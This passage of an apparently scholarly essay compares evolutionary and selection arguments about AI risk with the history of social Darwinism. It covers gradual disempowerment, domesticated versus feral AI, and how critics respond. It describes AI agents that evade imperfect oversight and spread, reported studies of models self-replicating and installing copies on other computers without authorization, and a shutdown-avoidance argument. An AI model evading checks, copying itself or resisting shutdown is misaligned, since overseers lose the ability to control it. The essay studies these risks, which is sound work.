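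The historical evidence for the argument is weaker than the economics. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, so being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they claim only a limit on how badly societies can treat people, since societies that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. The rentier states are better evidence, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while the state needs their contribution may therefore last for decades after that need ends, though Norway still depends on its citizens for nearly everything except part of its revenue.

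### The firm that refuses

Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about incentives. A company adopts AI because it is cheaper, just as the ten workshop owners adopted method A because they found it attractive. If incentives were the only pressure, an owner who valued human staff could accept lower profits and carry on. Kulveit and colleagues rule this out with a selection argument, though they phrase it in terms of incentives. They add that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

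Suppose 80 of 100 firms replace their staff with AI and 20 refuse on principle. If the 20 can survive, a fifth of firms will still employ people. But if half of the remaining refusers go bankrupt every ten years and AI-run firms replace them, only two or three will be left after thirty years, even though no owner has changed their mind. The argument that people cannot simply opt out therefore depends on how often refusing drives a firm out of business.

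This is plausible for firms, which do go bankrupt, but less so for states. Only about 200 states exist and they rarely disappear, which is partly why Campbell doubted that selection improves nations. A state that rejected AI would more likely fall behind and then change its policy, as Japan did after 1868. However, the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require such states to disappear. They fear that the most powerful countries would be those whose citizens had the least influence.

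They support this with two works on competition. In a 2024 article, Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that between rival states "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it is bad for people. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can dictate large-scale outcomes even when everyone is free to choose otherwise for a while. His argument gives a mechanism for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. He attributes much of technology's force to competition between the people who use it.

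A law that applied to every firm would remove the advantage of replacing staff with AI. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules but expect companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against them. They also warn that solving one problem can create another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

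Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* once in their main argument, for the general point that people influence social systems and those systems shape people's future. They do not mention his objection to evolutionary theories, which is that people learn from the past and then act differently. The objection applies to their argument, because governments that understood the danger of disempowerment might agree to stop it. Their account of lobbying and dependence is in effect a reply, but it shows only that agreement would be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe that people can still intervene.

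### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of catastrophe from AI had not produced a formal model of it. Researchers who study epidemics and climate change publish models that others can examine and criticize, and he wanted the same for AI.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes when some members of a population leave more successors than others. But the equation applies equally well to honest and dishonest agents, so researchers still have to find out which kind leaves more successors.

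Suppose a ruthless kind of AI agent earns its users more money, so that it leaves 12 successors for every 10 that an honest kind leaves. When people catch a ruthless agent, they withdraw it before anybody can copy it. If they catch 10% in each round, the ruthless kind leaves 10.8 successors for the honest kind's 10 and slowly spreads. If they catch 20%, it leaves 9.6 and declines. The ruthless kind therefore spreads only if people catch fewer than one in six, and neither Hendrycks nor his critics have measured the real figures.

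Kulveit and colleagues include a simple simulation, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. This partly meets Cowen's request, but only for one step of their argument. They do not model the displacement of firms that refuse AI or the decline in citizens' political influence.

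Cowen's request for a model is reasonable, because a verbal argument can obscure the conditions under which its conclusion would reverse. But the lack of a model is not evidence that AI is safe, and a model with invented numbers would not settle much either.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich offer the most detailed criticism of Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but consider it a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Variation in nature is mostly small and undirected, whereas engineers can foresee some effects of a change and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich do not adopt the simpler view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

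They compare this with domestication, in which people choose the traits they want, such as docility. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs as an example. Breeders select strongly against attacks on people, and owners often put down a dog that bites. Breeders have made some dogs aggressive towards other animals, but only because they wanted to. On this account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are somewhere in between.

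Boudry and Friederich argue that fierce competition between companies is compatible with domestication. They discuss aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he credits strict regulation for the 95% fall in deaths in American commercial flying over twenty years. Both points can be true. Aviation rewards safety because everyone hears about a crash and regulators can ground the aircraft. Competition would put less pressure on an AI system that misled its users without their noticing.

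Boudry and Friederich do agree with the other side that superintelligent AIs could become a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced without human supervision.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution" in *PNAS*. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with domestication and going feral.

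Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, unlike Boudry and Friederich, think that even breeding is risky. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits such as meat and wool, which do not help an animal to escape. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it escape. The three researchers also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Intelligence is not even necessary, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of far cleverer animals.

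Extending the earlier example shows how evasion spreads. The population now starts with 90 honest agents, nine ruthless ones that people can catch and one that they cannot. People catch half of the catchable ones in each round, so these leave only six successors for every ten that honest agents leave, and they soon die out. The agent that nobody can catch still leaves 12 for every ten. After 25 rounds, its descendants make up just over half of the population.

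This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on one fixed test, but it is weaker if inspectors keep improving their methods or if developers can examine how a system works as well as how it behaves. Animal breeders have never been able to read an animal's intentions in its brain, but AI researchers are trying to do something like that with their models.

Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a shorter commentary in *PNAS*. He argued that the danger depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the researchers had exaggerated how close the dangerous scenario is. In most of their examples from current AI development, people set the tests and choose what to copy, and the experiments in open-ended evolution take place in closed computer environments (sandboxes).

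Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks. Their appeal to the "converging" intuition of experts, including Hendrycks and themselves, adds little, because Boudry disputes that intuition.

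They want humans to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be hard now, because developers have already published many models that anyone can download and copy. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes a more practical suggestion. It accepts the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem as useful, but argues that regulators should have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become capable enough of evolving to need special controls.

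### How independent AI agents are in late 2026

When Hendrycks wrote in 2023, agents that could work for long without supervision were mostly a prediction. By late 2026, agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write much of the software that leading companies use to develop new models. Developers are therefore handing AIs part of the work of creating new AIs. Boudry and Friederich expected that AIs might eventually direct the design of other AIs, but this shift weakens the comparison between AI developers and dog breeders.

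Agents can also copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems did so without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and installed copies there without authorization. They also cite an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Critics of Hendrycks can no longer reasonably reply that software cannot reproduce unless a person tells it to.

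Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. An ecosystem scenario would also require the copies to find computing power, avoid removal and produce variants that differ in how well they do these things, over many generations. None of the studies they cite in their reply is evidence of such a population. People still choose which models to train, sell and withdraw, so AI in late 2026 is mostly in the breeder scenario, though it already has some of the abilities it would need to leave that scenario.

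### The older theories compared

| Argument | What selection acts on | How traits pass on | What does the selecting | Closest older theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI systems | Copying, adaptation and imitation | Users and companies under competition | Darwin on rival tribes |
| Kulveit and colleagues, on the economy and the state | Firms and, less clearly, states | Imitation of successful methods | Bankruptcy and rivalry between states | Bagehot on nations |
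| Kulveit and colleagues, on culture | Ideas and customs | Learning by people and AIs | Appeal to users; survival of followers | Keller on customs |
| Boudry and Friederich | AI systems | Design and copying | Developers and customers | Ward on farming |
| Müller and colleagues | AI systems that can evolve | Copying, including of learned abilities | Breeders or an open environment | Spencer on use-inheritance, combined with selection |

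AI systems have the use-inheritance that Spencer wrongly attributed to animals, because every copy of a model starts with the abilities the model learned in training. Spencer's theory therefore fits AI much better than it fits people. This kind of inheritance also means AI could change far faster than a species that depends on useful mutations.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states has the same problem as Bagehot's argument about armies, because copying can produce the same trend as selection. If most governments automate their administration in the next decade, researchers could tell whether copying or selection was the cause only by examining what happened to the governments that refused.

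None of these authors makes the old biological claim about people or thinks that the winners would deserve to win. Like the eugenicists Galton and Webb, who feared that the wrong people were multiplying and wanted society to control reproduction, Hendrycks and Müller's group fear that the wrong AI systems will multiply, and they want people to control copying. But a company can delete a dangerous model without relying on the eugenicists' premises about poverty and consent. The comparison would be more troubling if AI systems could suffer, which is one reason Hendrycks advises against building any that can.

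## Whether the history affects how the AI arguments are received

Both Hendrycks and Kulveit's group use selection to predict what will happen to society, as Bagehot and Kidd did. If the old suspicion of selection explanations is still strong, it should affect how people respond to these predictions, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The history could matter in three ways. Critics might reject the AI arguments because they associate them with social Darwinism. Authors might avoid Darwinian words to escape that association. Or critics might repeat old objections to evolutionary sociology under new names, perhaps without knowing where they came from. The history may instead have little effect, because most people in the debate come from computing, biology and philosophy and never learned to distrust selection.

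### Accusations of social Darwinism and eugenics

People in the AI debate accuse one another of social Darwinism. One target is accelerationism, the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." He argued that technology and markets make natural selection work for people "in the realm of ideas", so that the best ideas win. He also claimed that a campaign against technology and life used names such as "tech ethics" and "existential risk".

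Hallam Stevens, a historian of science and technology, replied in The Conversation article *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* that "a kind of social Darwinism" supported this outlook, as it had supported colonialism. He cited Andreessen's remark that smart people and smart societies outperform less smart ones. The label fits one part of the manifesto well, where Andreessen, like Carnegie, treated success in competition as a sign of merit. It fits less well elsewhere, because he did not mention heredity and wrote that anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" could contribute. He also saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, though he opposed a universal basic income.

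In *AI maximalists and the danger of social Darwinism*, Westenberg attacked the slogan "Embrace AI or be left behind". Westenberg conceded that the slogan might prove accurate, but objected to it as a heartless demand on people who will lose their jobs. Westenberg thus distinguished predicting an outcome from approving of it, which many critics of *Sociobiology* did not do. But Westenberg also traced the demand to Spencer and described him as a defender of Victorian hierarchies who wanted the unfit culled, though Spencer attributed most progress among civilized people to effort.

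The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds. Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who wrote of the "eclipse of Darwinism". He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

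Torres has also accused people who warn about AI of eugenics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it soon. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres objected that they still hope for superior posthuman beings in the long run, and called this "the most extreme version of eugenics imaginable". But Torres agreed that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate humanity. So the supposed link to eugenics did not lead even this very hostile critic to reject their prediction.

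Ozy Brennan's reply to Torres and Gebru resembles the revisionists' reply to Hofstadter. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan grants that they share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique, and that the acronym can help outsiders notice this. But Brennan thinks Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Vilaça (2026) similarly faults Torres for generalizing about transhumanists from very few texts. Hawkins's answer to the revisionists, that people can share a world view and disagree about policy, applies here too. But as with social Darwinism, a shared world view cannot explain why its holders want opposite things.

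None of these critics applied the charge to Hendrycks's selection argument or to *Gradual Disempowerment*. They objected to people who urge others to adopt AI, praise competition or hope for posthuman successors. A handful of articles cannot show what people say in seminars or referee reports, but these articles are no evidence that critics reject selection arguments about AI because of an association with social Darwinism.

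### Predicting replacement and welcoming it

The accusation has more basis against successionists, who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for "a new humanism" to oppose them.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to create a "worthy successor". He defines this as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it govern. The paper also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that artificial creatures could use finite resources to lead better lives than humans do, and concludes that people should eventually "engineer our extinction". Torres attributes to Larry Page the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution,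 but those words come from the physicist Max Tegmark's account of Page's position, so they are weaker evidence of what Page himself would say.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, collected more examples in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, compared AI with children whom parents guide and then let go. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and founded the effective accelerationism movement, argued that the universe favours matter that adapts to capture more energy. He wanted his movement to help this process along.

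Verdon's argument is the closest to the older tradition. He describes a process by which some arrangements of matter outlast others, then makes assisting that process a goal. Huxley's 1893 reply applies equally to him, because a universal process can still produce results that people have good reason to resist. The other arguments depend much less on selection. Shiller appeals to the quality of future lives, and Moravec and Sutton appeal to what parents feel for their offspring. Faggella lists ability to survive and moral value as separate qualities of a worthy successor, so he does not assume that whatever survives is good.

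People can also predict that AI will displace humanity without welcoming the prospect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading?* quotes a 2017 post in which Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed that humans might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" before dwindling into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Altman offered this as one of two possibilities, the other being a successful merger of people and machines, though the sentence sounds successionist out of context.

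| Author | Does the author expect AI to displace people? | Does the author welcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Probably, unless people intervene | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | It could happen gradually if present trends continue | No; they call it an existential catastrophe |
| Altman, in 2017 | Perhaps, if people and machines do not merge | No |
| Andreessen | No; he expects machines to serve people and the population to grow | Does not arise |
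| Faggella | He wants people to bring it about | Yes, if the successor is worthy |
| Shiller | His argument needs no forecast | Yes, once artificial lives would be better |

Hendrycks predicts that AI will displace humans and opposes this outcome, while Shiller recommends it without predicting it. Calling both of them social Darwinists confuses the claim that something will win with the claim that it should.

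Kulveit compares some accelerationist writing with fascism. He notes that Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who celebrated struggle and aggression and later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. In the same essay, Kulveit uses selection to explain successionism, a belief he considers false and dangerous. He argues that people who build AI while believing it may be catastrophic feel a painful tension, because they want to think of themselves as good. An idea that makes them heroes relieves the tension, so they adopt it and pass it on, whether or not it is true.

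Kulveit's essay does not follow any group of people over time, so it does not show that successionism spread for this reason. One reader replied that somebody could tell much the same story about belief in AI risk, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit answered that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of "doom" and agreed that he could have used several different examples. The reader was suspicious of the selection explanation because it seemed convenient to use against opponents, not because of eugenics or war.

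### Darwinian words

Hendrycks uses selection arguments openly, which is some evidence against the idea that authors hide them to protect themselves. He put "natural selection" in the title of his paper. In a slide for *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), a machine learning course, he used the heading "Darwinism Can Be Generalized Beyond Biology" above a list that included legal systems, political parties and car designs. On another slide he quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins's opinion that universal love and the welfare of the species "simply do not make evolutionary sense". An author worried about being called a social Darwinist would probably have left that quotation out. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry were equally open and put "new major transition in evolution" in their title.

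*Gradual Disempowerment* looks more like a case of avoidance. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduce their subject with phrases such as "civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics", use "gradual evolution" to mean only slow change, and present the displacement of firms that refuse AI mainly as a matter of incentives. Hodgson noticed a similar reticence in Nelson and Winter's book on economic change. But fear of Darwinian language probably doesn't explain the paper's wording, because its account of culture is openly Darwinian and Kulveit's later essay is about "memetic fitness", the tendency of some ideas to spread better than others.

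Boudry wrote in Quillette in 2026 that the debate about catastrophic AI risk pays "surprisingly little attention" to natural selection. He found the neglect strange, because selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and does not depend on what they are made of. We would expect this neglect if the old suspicion had kept people away from selection, but Boudry does not suggest that it did.

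His own account of the debate contains a simpler explanation. Most writers on AI risk rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. If that argument works, a single system could be dangerous without a population of competing AIs. Writers who accept it have little need to appeal to selection, whatever they think of its history.

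Others in the field also disagree about how neglected selection is. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the editor of a special issue on AI safety announced Boudry and Friederich's paper and called the evolutionary argument "influential", while agreeing that it had serious problems. Selection could be neglected and the argument still influential if many people know Hendrycks's argument but few build on it.

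### Jedlička and the older objections

Criticism by people who know social theory is the most likely place to find the old dispute continuing. One example is *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026 by Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

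Jedlička argues that both scenarios are still largely technological determinism, because they treat technology as the main force and give too little weight to what people do with it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. He also objects that the feedback in both scenarios always makes matters worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby against limits on it. Jedlička expects opposing feedback as well, as when job losses anger enough people to make governments impose limits.

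Third, he complains that the scenarios leave out organized conflict. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička imagines future politics dividing "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, from "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions.

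He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of superintelligent AI changes society enough to redirect AI. The sociologist Robert Merton described how depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction of disempowerment might instead alarm people into preventing it.

Jedlička's best point is about feedback, since a scenario in which every loop makes matters worse is almost certain to end badly. His complaint about conflict is weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why a state with automated police might not fear it. Jedlička's own examples partly support them. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and power looms spread despite their resistance. The screenwriters won limits on AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed writers, and *Gradual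 Disempowerment* warns that people will lose this kind of leverage. The examples suggest that resistance is most likely to succeed early, which is consistent with both sides' arguments.

Many of these charges resemble those once made against evolutionary sociology:

- Boas denied that all peoples climb the same ladder, and Jedlička denies that all countries will follow the same path with AI.
- Penrose complained that biological analogies leave out people's conscious decisions, and Jedlička complains that the AI scenarios make people onlookers.
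- Fracchia and Lewontin wanted more attention to institutions and coercion, and Jedlička wants more attention to institutions and conflict.
- Giddens argued that people who know their history act differently, and Jedlička argues that people who expect superintelligence will act differently.

There are several reasons to doubt that the new objections descend from the old ones, even though they resemble them. Jedlička's main text mentions neither Darwin nor Spencer. To support his objection that agency and conflict are neglected, he cites the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Ralf Dahrendorf, who in 1959 criticized the theories of Talcott Parsons and his followers for making society look too stable and harmonious. That objection therefore descends at least partly from criticism of Parsons, who by 1959 had spent decades trying to keep selection out of sociology.

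Jedlička makes the same charges against Kasirzadeh, whose scenario does not depend on selection. He does not address the step in *Gradual Disempowerment* that does rely on selection, the claim that firms and states that resist AI will lose out to those that do not. Someone mainly suspicious of selection would probably have started with that claim.

Similar objections can arise independently of this history. Any theory that forecasts the future of society from impersonal pressures invites the reply that people may organize and change course. For example, Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* accuses the English philosopher Nick Land of "historical determinism". Land holds that capitalism transforms everything and that nobody can redirect it, a position the article traces to the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari rather than to Darwin. A 2026 article in CounterPunch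 attacks Land for putting the dynamics of a system above human values, again without mentioning social Darwinism.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide further evidence that the complaint is not specifically about selection. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered social agency, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

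### Who takes part

The objections that Hendrycks has received so far are mostly about whether his premises are true. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Tyler Cowen replied that people will at first reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few employers want ruthless assistants. He added that owners might control AI agents as they control human agents, with contracts that reward good work. He did not object to the use of Darwin, and when he asked for a formal model, he assumed that evolutionary biology could supply one. Boudry and Friederich's objection was about who controls reproduction. They also quote Yann LeCun's argument that AI never went through natural selection. LeCun was answering fears of AI in general, not Hendrycks, but his argument is also about a question of fact.

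These are the objections one would expect from economists, computer scientists and philosophers who regard selection as an ordinary kind of explanation. Like most of the other evidence, they fit the view that the history of social Darwinism has little effect on this debate. Critics have applied the label "social Darwinism" to other targets, the authors use Darwinian words freely, and Jedlička's objections have other sources.

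The support is weak, however, because it comes from a small number of mostly English texts that nobody sampled systematically. It may also reflect who chose to take part. Sociologists who distrust selection might see Hendrycks's title and read no further. Others might stay away because they care more about the harm AI does now, or because much of the debate takes place on blogs they don't read. An observer can't tell these groups apart. The old suspicion could therefore strongly affect who joins the debate but be almost undetectable in what participants write.

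### How researchers could find out

A citation study could begin with every work that cites Hendrycks's paper or *Gradual Disempowerment*. It could follow the method of Bareis and colleagues, who searched two databases with fixed terms, found 233 items, and narrowed these to 81 by removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two reviewers read each paper in the final sample. The citation study would also have to include blogs. For each critic, researchers could record their field, their objections and the works they cite in support. The researchers would have to read the arguments, because a search for "social Darwinism" would miss critics who made the old objections in other words.

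The study would need to compare criticism of the selection arguments with criticism of another argument, such as instrumental convergence. Suppose 40 of 100 critics of the selection arguments complain of determinism, and 38 of 100 critics of instrumental convergence do too. The complaint would then have little to do with selection. If only ten critics of instrumental convergence made it, selection would be a more likely cause, though researchers would still have to allow for other differences between the arguments. The critics' references could then show whether they had learned the objection from opponents of evolutionary sociology.

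A survey could reach people who have written nothing about AI. Researchers could ask sociologists, economists and computer scientists to judge two selection explanations, one of why some labour unions disbanded and another of why firms that keep human staff rather than use AI might disappear. Sociologists who rejected both would probably be objecting to selection explanations in general. Those who accepted only the one about unions would more likely be objecting to the forecast about AI. The survey should also ask how capable respondents expect AI to become, and whether and why they have avoided the subject. Questions about social Darwinism should come last so that they do not influence the other answers.

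An experiment like the one suggested earlier for reviewers could test the effect of the words directly. Half the readers would read that "natural selection will eliminate firms that keep human staff", and half that "competition will drive firms that keep human staff out of business". Both versions would give the same mechanism, evidence and conclusion. Readers would rate how plausible the argument is, whether its author approves of the outcome, and whether they approve of it themselves. If readers of the Darwinian version found the argument less plausible and more often thought the author approved, the old association with Social Darwinism would be a good explanation.

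Researchers could also give half of each group a sentence in which the author calls the outcome a disaster. About 200 readers for each of the four versions would be enough to detect a ten-point fall, from 50% to 40%, in the share who found the argument plausible when it used Darwinian words. Detecting whether the added sentence removed that fall would take nearly 800 readers for each version, because researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two percentages. They should recruit social scientists and computer scientists separately, since averaging their results could hide an effect that occurs only among social scientists.
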